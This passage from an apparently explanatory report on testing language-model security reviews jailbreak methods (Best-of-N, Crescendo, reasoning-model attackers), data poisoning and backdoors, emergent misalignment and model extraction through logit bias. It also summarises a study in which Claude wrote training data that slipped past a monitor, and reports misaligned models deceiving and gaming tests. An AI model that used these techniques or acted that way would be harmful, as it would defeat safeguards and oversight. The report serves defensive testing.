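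*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) found the same power law in a small Llama 3.1 model. But *PANDAS* (2025) reports that adding examples did not always strengthen the attack on the small open models it tested. It suggests that developers may have trained some of these models to resist attacks of a particular length.

Random variation needs even less skill. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) took 159 harmful requests, scrambled letters and changed capitals at random, and sent up to 10,000 versions of each until the model complied. They broke GPT-4o on 89% of requests and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 78%. A single unaltered request broke Sonnet 0.6% of the time. The success rate rose so regularly with the number of versions that results from 1,000 predicted the rate at 10,000 to within a few percentage points. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) shows that such forecasts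 have a limit, because in any finite set of requests the pattern changes once only the hardest one is left.

When Hughes and colleagues sent a prompt that had produced a harmful reply again, it worked only about 20% of the time. Changing the capitalization had made the model's replies more varied, and with enough tries one of them was harmful, whatever the particular arrangement of capitals. A tester who sends each prompt once and records a refusal has therefore learned little about how the model would respond to an attacker who uses a script to send many variations.

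The method also worked on images and speech. Requests shown as images succeeded less often than typed requests on the same model, for example 56% of the time compared with 87% on GPT-4o. Microsoft's red team found that images worked better than text on one of its models, so testers should try every kind of input a system accepts.

### Escalation over several turns

In a multi-turn attack, no single message needs to look harmful. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) describes one version, called Crescendo. The attacker begins with a general question on a related subject, then repeatedly asks the model to expand on parts of its own replies, moving a little closer to the forbidden content each time. The attack relies on the model's tendency to follow patterns and to give weight to recent text, particularly its own. If the model refuses, the attacker goes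 back a step and rewords the last message.

Russinovich and colleagues tried ten forbidden tasks by hand on seven chat models, with at most four attempts at each task. They succeeded in 69 of the 70 cases, although a separate filter blocked the finished answer in two of those. They also automated the attack, and the automated version beat the other methods they compared by at least 29 percentage points on GPT-4. Safety benchmarks at the time tested only single messages, so they could not have detected this weakness to attacks spread over several messages.

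The main families differ in what they demand of an attacker:

| Family | Access | Cost | Transfer between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role play and reframing | Black-box | A person's time, or nothing for a copied template | Uneven; fades when developers train against a template |
| Encodings and rare languages | Black-box | A free converter or translator | Only to models that can read the text |
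| Rewriting (PAIR, TAP) | Black-box, plus an attacking model and a judge | Usually a few dozen queries per success in 2023 | Partial; PAIR prompts that broke GPT-4 worked on GPT-3.5 65% of the time, but on Claude 2 never |
| Token search (GCG) | White-box access to at least one model | About 256,000 evaluations | Partial, and best between related models |
| Many examples | Black-box, with room for a long prompt | Hundreds of sample conversations, and the price of a very long input | Worked on models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Meta |
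| Random variation | Black-box, with a high message limit | $9 to run 100 versions on GPT-4o in 2024 | The method transfers; a winning prompt is unreliable even on the same model |
| Multi-turn escalation | Black-box, in a continuing conversation | A few messages, sometimes repeated | The strategy transfers; a transcript may not, because each message builds on the last reply |

### Cisco's comparison of single-turn and multi-turn tests

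In *Proprietary Problems*, a Cisco study, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI with single-turn and multi-turn attacks. Each model received the same 2,006 single-turn prompts. The multi-turn test consisted of 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations, in which the attacker could adapt to the replies. Attack success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% for single-turn prompts and from 7.89% to 88.30% for multi-turn attacks.

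| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | +18.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |
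| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.06 |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 |

The other four Claude models had multi-turn rates between 12.97% and 16.20%, and the two smaller versions of GPT-5.4 had rates just above 12%. GPT-5.4 was about twice as vulnerable to multi-turn attacks as its smaller versions.

Between the single-turn and multi-turn tests, the attack success rates of Amazon's three Nova models changed in the opposite direction from those of most other models. Nova 2 Lite and Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning were only 0.1 percentage points apart in the single-turn test, but in the multi-turn test Nova 2 Lite had the lowest rate of all 15 models and Grok the highest. A buyer who saw only the single-turn results would have missed this difference. The multi-turn results alone would have made Nova 2 Lite look like the safest model, even though about a third of the single prompts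 had jailbroken it.

So neither test can replace the other, and a multi-turn test is not simply a harder version of a single-turn one. Which result matters more depends on the threat model. The bank's assistant holds conversations with customers, so its owner should worry about GPT-5.4's rise in the multi-turn test. If the bank used a model to sort incoming emails one at a time, Nova 2 Lite's weakness against single prompts would matter more.

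Conley and Chang do not establish why the Nova models did better in conversation. It may be because the single-turn set contained many ready-made manipulations. The most successful kind, which Cisco labels "Imposter AI", worked 37.5% of the time across all the models. The multi-turn attacks used broader strategies, of which role play succeeded most often (29.89%) and Crescendo least often (20.04%). The two tests were also not matched request by request, so part of each gap may come from differences in what the attackers asked for.

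The multi-turn figures are calculated per attack, and each conversation contained about five attacks. If an attacker failed four times in a conversation and succeeded on the fifth try, the ASR for that conversation would be 20%, even though the attacker eventually succeeded. The share of conversations that ended in a success could therefore be well above the published rates. But Cisco chose its prompts partly because they were known to work, and tested the models without the filters and system prompts of a finished product, so the rates do not predict how often the models would fail in ordinary use.

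### Reasoning models as attackers and defenders

Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer, which also helps them plan an attack. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, gave four of these models a system prompt telling them to jailbreak a target, then let them converse with it for ten turns without human help. They tested nine targets with 70 harmful requests. The reported success rate of 97.14% is the share of requests (68 of 70) that drew a fully harmful answer in at least one pairing of attacker and target. It doesn't measure how often a single conversation succeeded.

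Among the targets, DeepSeek-V3 gave a fully harmful answer to 90% of the requests, GPT-4o to 61%, and Claude 4 Sonnet to under 3%. When the researchers put the requests to the targets directly, even DeepSeek-V3 gave such answers only about 4% of the time, so the high rates came from the conversations. Among the attackers, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 90% of the requests, but Qwen3 235B succeeded on only 13%, because it often explained its strategy to the target or confused its role with the target's.

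By 2026 developers were training models specifically to find jailbreaks, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red, so a low success rate for jailbreak attempts written by people is now weak evidence that a model is safe.

Reasoning can also help the defender. In Cisco's test, turning it on cut Grok 4.1 Fast's multi-turn ASR from 88.30% to 43.47%. A customer may not know which setting a product uses, so testers should record it. But reasoning alone is not enough. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the four attacker models used by Hagendorff and colleagues, gave fully harmful answers to 71% of the requests when it was the target.

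Developers also train models on known attacks and screen incoming messages. Anthropic tried both against many-shot jailbreaking in 2024. After training, the attack still worked when the prompt contained more examples. Classifying and altering prompts before they reached the model worked better, and in one case cut the attack success rate from 61% to 2%. The strongest current models are far better protected than those of 2023, but the automated attack on Fable 5 showed that they are not immune.

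### An honest question in unusual words

Whether a message counts as a jailbreak depends on what the developer set the model to refuse, not on the user's motives. This definition is awkward for dual-use questions, whose answers can serve both honest and harmful purposes.

Suppose a developer has trained a model to refuse requests for instructions on opening safes. A locksmith trying to open a safe whose owner has died asks the model for help in the slang of his trade. The model answers because its safety training did not cover that slang, though it would have refused the same question in plain English. His message is a jailbreak, even though he told the truth and was not trying to get around anything. Wei and colleagues define a jailbreak attack more narrowly, as an attempt to get an answer to a forbidden prompt by submitting a modified version of it. The locksmith modified nothing, so his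 message is not an attack by their definition, but the model still failed, and a burglar could send the same message.

If the developer's rule allows the model to help tradespeople, the answer is correct, and refusing him would be over-refusal, the refusal of a harmless request. But the model cannot check who he is. Hagendorff and colleagues' attackers presented their requests as education or research in 69% of their messages and used dense technical jargon in 44%, so neither a professional tone nor specialist language is good evidence of honesty. Treating both as signs of an attack would lead the model to refuse the people with the most reason to ask. Claude v1.3 made this kind of mistake in 2023, when it refused a harmless control question because it was inside a role-play prompt.

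Testers should write down the developer's rule before they start, and judge each reply against it rather than against the user's supposed motives. They should also include honest questions in slang, dialect and technical shorthand, and count wrongful refusals as failures. If the developer has no clear rule for a dual-use question, nobody can say whether asking it is a jailbreak, and the testers should report the missing rule as a finding.

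## Poisoned data and backdoors at the training layer

An attacker at the training layer changes what the model learns, perhaps months before anyone uses it, whereas a jailbreak attacks a finished model. Data poisoning means planting material in training data to change what the model learns. A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when a trigger, such as a particular word, is present. Harmful fine-tuning is further training that, intentionally or not, weakens a finished model's safeguards or teaches it bad behaviour. These terms overlap, since an attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning a fine-tuning set.

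### What the attacker controls

| Material or access | Possible attacker | What he can change |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | Anyone who can publish a page or edit a public one | Some of the documents a developer may collect for pretraining |
| Instruction data | A contractor who writes example replies | What the model learns to answer |
| Preference labels | A worker who ranks replies | Which replies RLHF rewards |
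| A fine-tuning service | A customer who uploads his own training set | Every new example, but only for his own copy of the model |

Web text is the easiest training data for attackers to add to, but they cannot be sure that a developer will collect their additions. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, cite an estimate that someone could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would be about 0.27% of one common pretraining dataset. Instruction data reaches the model more directly. They also cite a 2023 experiment in which 100 poisoned examples made a model treat chosen phrases as negative.

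*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows how an attacker can corrupt preference labels by swapping the preferred and rejected replies whenever the prompt contains the trigger. The model that scores replies then learns to reward the wrong one. This may take more effort than poisoning instruction data. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which attackers who controlled less than about 5% of the preference data could not create a backdoor that worked across harmful requests.

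Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list the customer of a fine-tuning service separately from someone who corrupts a developer's data. A customer who poisons his own data only has to hide this from the service's checks. Poisoned retrieval stores and tampered model files belong to other layers because neither attack works through training.

### How a trigger becomes tied to a behaviour

Suppose someone wants a model to write in rhyme whenever a certain made-up word appears in its input. They publish pages in which ordinary prose precedes the word and a rhyme follows it. During training, the model assigns a low probability to the rhyme because the preceding text is prose. The training software then adjusts the weights to make the rhyme more probable.

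On its own, that adjustment might make the model slightly more inclined to rhyme everywhere. But the model also trains on a huge number of ordinary passages without the word, and those adjustments push it back towards prose. The weights can satisfy both kinds of document only by producing rhyme when the word is present and prose when it is absent. In symbols, training lowers the sum of

−log p(*y* | *x*) over clean documents and −log p(*r* | *x*, *t*) over poisoned ones,

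where *x* is the preceding text, *y* its ordinary continuation, *t* the trigger and *r* the rhyme. If *t* almost never occurs in clean documents, the two terms hardly conflict. The model can learn the backdoor without getting worse at anything else, and more clean text does little to correct it, because none of that text shows the word followed by prose.

### The 250-document study

Earlier researchers had usually assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. Souly and colleagues, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested that assumption in October 2025 by pretraining 72 models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The standard amount of training data was 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, but some of the smaller models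 trained on half or double that amount. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and ran every combination three times.

Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a made-up keyword, then several hundred random tokens. The keyword was meant to trigger gibberish. To test whether the attack worked, the researchers gave each model 300 passages with and without the keyword and compared the perplexity of its continuations, a measure of how improbable the tokens are. An increase of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably degraded.

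The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size. Anthropic's charts show a final increase of about 240 for the smallest model and 400 or more for the other three. With 500 documents, the final increase was between about 355 and 460 for all four sizes.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The table compares that total with the standard training sets for the smallest and largest models.

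| | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 600 million | 13 billion |
| Training tokens | 12 billion | 260 billion |
| Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |
| Poisoned documents needed to fill 0.1% | About 7,100 | About 155,000 |

If attackers need a fixed number of poisoned documents, a larger training set doesn't make their work harder, and developers collect text from more places as they expand it. The largest models would be the safest only if attackers had to poison a fixed percentage of the data. Poisoned documents also become harder to find as the training set grows. At 1,000 tokens per document, the largest training set would contain about 260 million documents. A developer who read 10,000 of them at random would have roughly a 1% chance of seeing any of the 250 poisoned ones.

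Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in two other settings. They resumed pretraining an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, even when their share of the data varied from 0.1% to 5%. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

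The main experiment tested a narrow, low-stakes behaviour, so it does not establish that 250 documents could make a model leak data or write insecure code. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The models also had no further training as assistants, and when the researchers continued pretraining the German-switching model on clean text, its backdoor slowly weakened. Anthropic adds that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any document into a developer's dataset, rather than the number of documents, because someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer.

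### Backdoors that survive further training

*Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues, made backdoors a prominent safety concern. The researchers trained models to behave helpfully under evaluation and harmfully in deployment. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) recounts that the trigger could be as ordinary as the current year in a system prompt. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the behaviour survived RLHF, fine-tuning on good examples, and adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs that provoke bad behaviour. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better, so the models looked safer than they were.

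Researchers have since developed better ways to remove backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a variant of adversarial training that disturbs the model's internal calculations instead of its prompts. This variant removed backdoors more effectively from the tested models, even when the defenders did not know the trigger.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted backdoors during pretraining, unlike Hubinger and colleagues, and tested whether they survived the later stages of training, unlike Souly and colleagues. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The planted behaviour was to download and run a script from the attacker's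 website, and the attacker could rewrite that script at any time.

One trigger was any file path containing the name "anthropic", which might appear in a user's own request. With this trigger, the largest agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7% of the test requests, compared with 51.9% for the middle agent and 13.1% for the smallest. A trigger made of rare punctuation marks worked on only 10.5% of requests for the largest agent. Without a trigger, the agents issued the command in at most 0.06% of samples, and their scores on ordinary capability tests did not reveal the backdoor.

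The attack rarely worked immediately after pretraining, because the models had not yet learned the format of a conversation. Fine-tuning on clean examples taught them the format, and the backdoor then worked. A developer who tested only the pretrained model could therefore have missed the backdoor and approved the model.

Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, or 100 million tokens, about 240 times as many as in the 250-document study. The largest model still issued the command in some tests when the share was 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens, which is close to the earlier study's 420,000. So a dose about that small can sometimes plant a dangerous behaviour, but the high success rate came from the larger dose.

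### Fine-tuning that removes refusals

A customer who fine-tunes a model may not need a trigger to weaken its refusals. Refusals are trained tendencies, so training the model on examples in which it complies with forbidden requests makes it less likely to refuse, including for requests outside those examples. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang cite a 2023 paper by Qi and colleagues, whose title says that fine-tuning compromises safety "even when users do not intend to". If the bank trains its assistant on old customer chats in which staff almost always helped, the model may learn to refuse less.

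A trigger makes the damage easier to hide. *Sequential Data Poisoning* reports an experiment with 24,500 fine-tuning examples, 4,500 of which taught the model to refuse. Poisoning 90 of those refusals (2%) gave an attack success rate above 90% on harmful prompts with the trigger and near zero on those without it. This kind of attack does not require access to the model's weights. Souly and colleagues also planted backdoors in GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

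### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code and found that the models also misbehaved on tasks unrelated to programming. According to the abstract, which Willison (2025) reproduces, the models gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and asserted that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment and found it was strongest in GPT-4o and one of the Qwen coding models.

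According to a referee's summary of *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, the broad misalignment did not appear in a control experiment where users in the training examples deliberately asked for insecure code. So insecure code alone does not explain the effect, which appeared only when the training examples showed an assistant giving insecure code to users who had not asked for it.

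*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* produced the effect more reliably using three new datasets, including one of bad medical advice. The resulting small models gave misaligned answers 40% of the time and coherent ones 99% of the time, compared with 6% and 69% before. All nine models in the study, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, became misaligned.

A short test can miss this misbehaviour, however. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that it varied across evaluation questions. It can also be rare. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, identified a pattern of internal activity in Qwen2.5-32B that causes emergent misalignment. Transplanting it into a related model made 2.83% of the replies misaligned. At that rate, a tester who read 50 replies would have about a one-in-four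 chance of seeing no misaligned replies. Drake and Eberstadt could also screen for the pattern directly, at least in the Qwen models they tested.

### Training data that passes screening

Developers screen training data for harmful content, but harmless-looking text can still teach bad behaviour. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic by instructing a Claude model to write training data that would misalign a small research model while passing a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production. Claude could practise against the monitor and, given enough attempts, it succeeded, mostly by hiding the bad behaviour in fiction and role play.

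The researchers deliberately favoured the attacker. An outside attacker would not normally be able to practise on the monitor, and a real developer has other defences. The experiment therefore shows that such data exists and that an automated attacker can find it, but not how often someone would get it into a real training run. Developers can use the examples to test and improve later monitors.

*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) points to the same gap without an attacker who practises. It compares two kinds of text that teach a model the same seven false facts, but only one kind misaligns the model. Two screening models flagged neither kind. A word-counting classifier told them apart with 89.3% accuracy, but its accuracy fell to 59.6%, not far above chance, on a fact it had not seen. It had learned the wording of particular facts rather than what made one kind harmful. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment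 via Context Confusion* (2026) likewise warns that filtering examples one by one may not be enough, because replies that are acceptable in their original context can still misalign a model.

### Clean data that strengthens the poison

Clarke and colleagues showed in November 2026 why it is unsafe for a developer to approve a suspicious batch of data just because training a model on that batch alone has no visible effect.

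In one experiment, researchers told a model to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. An earlier study had found that a model can pass on a trait through unrelated data of this kind, an effect called subliminal learning, and Anthropic had concluded that filtering might be unable to stop it even in principle. But training a second copy of the model on 5,000 of Michael's lists had no visible effect, and the copy never answered in German.

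The researchers then mixed the same lists with 100,000 clean ones, written for other users by a model without the German instruction. The trained model now answered Michael in German 72.0% of the time and everyone else in English. Longer training on the poisoned lists alone did not have this effect, and twenty times as many poisoned lists without clean ones raised the German rate to 4.0% at most. In training sets of a fixed size, the backdoor was strongest when about 30% of the examples were poisoned and disappeared when all of them were.

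The same thing happened with a harmful trait. The poisoned examples showed an assistant gaming the tests that graded its work, under a system prompt instructing it to care only about passing. After training on these examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under that prompt, up from 4.3% before training. When only 20% of the examples were poisoned and the rest were clean answers to similar tasks, the rate was 15.7% under that prompt and 4.5% under a normal assistant prompt.

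Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple regression model. Every poisoned example contains both the task (continuing numbers) and the trigger (Michael), so the training data cannot show which of them goes with German. The learner attributes German mostly to the task, because the task is the larger feature and a small change there is enough to fit the data. Michael's name in an ordinary conversation then does nothing. Clean examples contain the task without German, which leaves only the name to explain it. In this model, the share of the trait that the trigger brings out is

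L = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* *n*𝒸)).

Here *n*ₚ and *n*𝒸 are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* measures how closely the clean tasks resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* represent the model's resistance to changing how it responds to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With *a* = 50, *c* = 1,500 and *q* = 1, the formula gives L = 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 76% when 100,000 clean examples are added. These results match the experiment well, but the researchers chose the constants for illustration, so the match is weak evidence that the explanation is right. The formula also fails to explain why another model, Gemma, learned the German trait from about 50,000 poisoned examples with no clean data.

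Clean data does not always strengthen the effect of poisoned data. It made little difference in the 250-document study and weakened the effect in some earlier work. The outcome depends partly on how closely the clean data resembles the poisoned examples. When Clarke and colleagues used maths word problems as the clean data in the test-gaming experiment, the misalignment rate was 6.0%, no higher than with the poisoned data alone. They worked mostly with two small models and fine-tuned only a small set of added weights, so the size of the effect in a large developer's training run is unknown. Even so, testing a suspicious batch on its own cannot show that the full mixture is safe.

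### Why ordinary prompts rarely find a trigger

A tester who does not know the trigger can only include it in a prompt by chance. If one ordinary prompt in a million contains it, the tester needs about three million prompts for a 95% chance of using it once. Random strings are no better, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ possible three-token triggers, and trying them all at 100 million a day would take about 27,000 years. Using the trigger once may not be enough, since the model may respond to it only some of the time.

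The jailbreak searches described earlier improve a prompt step by step, which requires a signal that the prompt is getting closer to working. A precise backdoor may give no such signal, because a prompt that almost matches the trigger produces normal behaviour.

Asking a model to write freely does not help much in finding a backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) sampled 512 short texts, without a prompt, from a model with a backdoor about Harry Potter, and only one text had anything to do with the backdoor. A tester who gives an agent realistic file paths, names and dates may set off a naturally occurring trigger by accident, but will probably miss a trigger that is a rare string.

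### How testers examine the training layer

The most informative test, included in the bank's test plan, compares a deliberately poisoned trial run with a clean one. Testers should vary the number of poisoned examples and keep the clean data as close as possible to the real mixture, because Clarke and colleagues' results depended on the clean data. They should also try prompts that resemble the trigger, to see how precise the backdoor is, and test the model again after every later training step. The comparison measures how vulnerable a training process is, but it cannot show whether someone has already poisoned the real data.

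To test whether outsiders can get material into the training data, a tester plants a harmless, unique phrase, known as a canary, somewhere an outsider could add text, such as a customer's chat message. The tester then checks whether the filters remove it and whether it reaches the final training set. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list canaries among the defences for pretraining, where they can also reveal memorised text. If a canary entered in the bank's chat window reached next month's fine-tuning set, it would show that any customer could contribute training data.

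Trigger search starts from a suspect model instead. Microsoft's scanner, Trigger in the Haystack, tries to make the model reproduce poisoned examples that it has memorised. It then looks for strings that recur in those examples and ranks them by their effect on the model's outputs and internal attention. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models whose backdoors produced a fixed output, with no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, a true false-alarm rate of one in five could still produce that result. The scanner may also miss triggers that vary or depend on context. It uses the same kind of free sampling that produced only one relevant text in 512 for the Harry Potter backdoor.

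Other tools detect the behaviour instead of the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes probes, which are small classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input. These probes almost perfectly separated the moments when known sleeper agents were about to misbehave from ordinary ones. They worked without any information about the trigger, but they had nothing to detect until someone supplied the trigger. Such a probe is therefore more useful for monitoring a system in use than for testing it before release.

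A blind audit tests the auditors and their tools. One team plants a behaviour in some models and leaves others clean, and a second team has to identify the altered models and the behaviour. The clean models matter because auditors who expect a backdoor may report one that isn't there. Rando and colleagues ran a competition in 2024 to find backdoors in aligned models, but the entrants knew the models had backdoors, which makes the task easier than a real audit.

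Whoever fine-tunes a model should repeat its safety tests each time, even when the new data looks harmless. The bank should run the same requests on the rented model and the fine-tuned one, then count new failures to refuse and new refusals of honest questions. Some requests should have nothing to do with banking, because emergent misalignment appears outside the subject of the training data. Others should copy the format and system prompts of the training examples. In Clarke and colleagues' experiment, a system prompt that resembled but did not match the one in the poisoned examples raised the misalignment rate to 9.5%, about twice the rate under the normal prompt.

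## Model extraction and data leakage at the model layer

People use the word "extraction" for at least four attacks at the model layer. In parameter recovery, attackers calculate some of the model's weights from its outputs. In distillation, they train another model on the original model's replies until it behaves much like the original. In training-data extraction, they get a model to reproduce text it memorised. In weight theft, they copy the files that hold the weights, usually by breaking into a server or bribing someone with access.

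Published guides often merge these attacks. OWASP defines "model exfiltration" as the theft of a model's parameters or its functionality, which could describe any of them except training-data extraction. The legal-affairs site Lawfare treats "distillation attacks" and "model extraction attacks" as the same thing. Testers need to distinguish them because the defences differ. A provider that stops returning token probabilities makes parameter recovery harder, but this barely hinders distillation and doesn't protect the files on the provider's servers.

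### Recovering a layer from its outputs

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, showed that an ordinary customer of an AI service could calculate part of the model behind it. Their attack recovers the last layer. Just before a model chooses a token, it has condensed the whole input into a list of *d* numbers called the hidden state, *h*. The last layer is a matrix *W* with one row of *d* numbers for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying the two gives every token a score, called a logit:

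*z* = *Wh*.

The model then converts the logits into probabilities. The hidden state contains far fewer numbers than the vocabulary has tokens. Meta's first LLaMA models, for example, have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens but hidden states of 4,096 to 8,192 numbers.

Every list of logits is therefore a weighted sum of the same *d* columns of *W*, where the weights are the entries of *h*. The lists span at most *d* dimensions, however many prompts an attacker sends, so after about *d* prompts each new list is a weighted sum of earlier ones.

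Suppose a toy model has four tokens and a hidden dimension of two. The rows of *W* are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1). An attacker, who cannot see *W*, sends three prompts. Their hidden states, also invisible to the attacker, are (1, 2), (3, 1) and (−1, 3). The model returns

*z*₁ = (1, 2, 3, 0), *z*₂ = (3, 1, 4, 5) and *z*₃ = (−1, 3, 2, −5).

The third list is exactly twice the first minus the second. Three unrelated lists of four numbers would almost never be related in this way, and every further prompt would give another combination of *z*₁ and *z*₂. The attacker concludes that the hidden dimension is two.

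With thousands of lists, the attacker finds the dimension by computing singular values, which measure how far the lists extend in each independent direction. For the toy model, these values are about 8.0, 6.3 and 0. On a real model, rounding errors turn the zeros into small numbers, so the attacker looks for the steepest drop. Carlini and colleagues found the drop after 2,047 values on Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a hidden dimension of 2,048. On GPT-2 Small, they found 757 dimensions instead of the official 768 because the model effectively uses only 757.

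The same lists also reveal *W*, up to an unknown invertible matrix. If the attacker writes *z*₁ and *z*₂ side by side as columns, the resulting matrix has the rows (1, 3), (2, 1), (3, 4) and (0, 5). This matrix equals *WG*, where the columns of *G* are the two hidden states that the attacker never saw. Its entries generally differ from those of *W*, but the linear relations between the tokens' rows are the same. For example, the third row is the sum of the first two in both matrices. More queries cannot determine *G*, because a model with the last layer *WG* and hidden states *G*⁻¹*h* would give exactly the same logits.

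### What the attack cost and how providers responded

No commercial service that the researchers knew of returned complete logits. OpenAI's interface returned the logarithms of the probabilities of the five likeliest tokens, and it let customers add a bias to the logits of tokens they chose. That was enough. A large bias *B* on four tokens lifts them into the top five beside the token that would have come first anyway. If *y* is a reported log-probability, *i* one of the four tokens and *r* the original favourite, then

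*z*ᵢ − *z*ᵣ = *y*ᵢ − *y*ᵣ − *B*.

Working through the vocabulary four tokens at a time gives every token's logit relative to that of the most likely token. With OpenAI's permission, the researchers tried this on five of its models.

| OpenAI model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of the whole matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
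| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five dimensions were right and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. For ada and babbage, the recovered matrices matched the real ones almost exactly once the researchers corrected for *G*.

A rival could use the hidden dimension to estimate a model's total size, which companies often keep secret. But Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack past the last layer and no immediate practical harm from someone stealing that layer. They presented the result as proof that outsiders can steal some exact parameters of a commercial model.

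OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after the researchers warned them, either blocking the attack or making it more expensive. One defence the paper suggests is to refuse requests that use both the bias and the log-probabilities. Hiding the log-probabilities while keeping the bias is weaker, because an attacker can raise a token's bias until the model outputs it, which reveals how far its logit was below that of the most likely token. The best such attack needed 3.7 queries per logit instead of 0.25. Removing the bias would work better, but some customers use it to control the model's output. A provider can also pad the last layer with fake dimensions, as the researchers did to make GPT-2 Small look 1,024 wide.

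Each of the two features looks harmless alone, so a tester who checks an interface one setting at a time would miss the attack.

### Distillation

In distillation, a "student" model learns to imitate the replies of a "teacher" model. This is ordinary fine-tuning on example replies, except that another model wrote the examples. The student can be much smaller than the teacher, and its weights need not resemble the teacher's. Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and some, including the Chinese company DeepSeek, allow others to distil theirs. Most of the dispute over distillation concerns competitors who do it without permission.

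A competitor can collect a model's written reasoning as well as its final answers. The reasoning is especially useful for training a student model because it shows how to reach an answer. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, which provides the reward that reinforcement learning needs.

A provider cannot withhold its replies from paying customers, so it has to recognise which of them are using those replies to copy its model. A single prompt is rarely enough to identify them. In Anthropic's example, the prompt asks for expert data analysis with complete reasoning, but hundreds of accounts together send variations of it tens of thousands of times. Other signs include synchronised traffic and payment methods shared between accounts.

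Per-account limits can miss an extraction campaign that spreads its requests across many accounts. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) advises providers to watch for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, which would catch a careless campaign. But according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 accounts. That is an average of under six requests per account per day, fewer than many honest customers send. To detect such a campaign, the provider has to link the accounts, and banning one group may not end it. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts that it attributed to Alibaba, the traffic moved to a second group.

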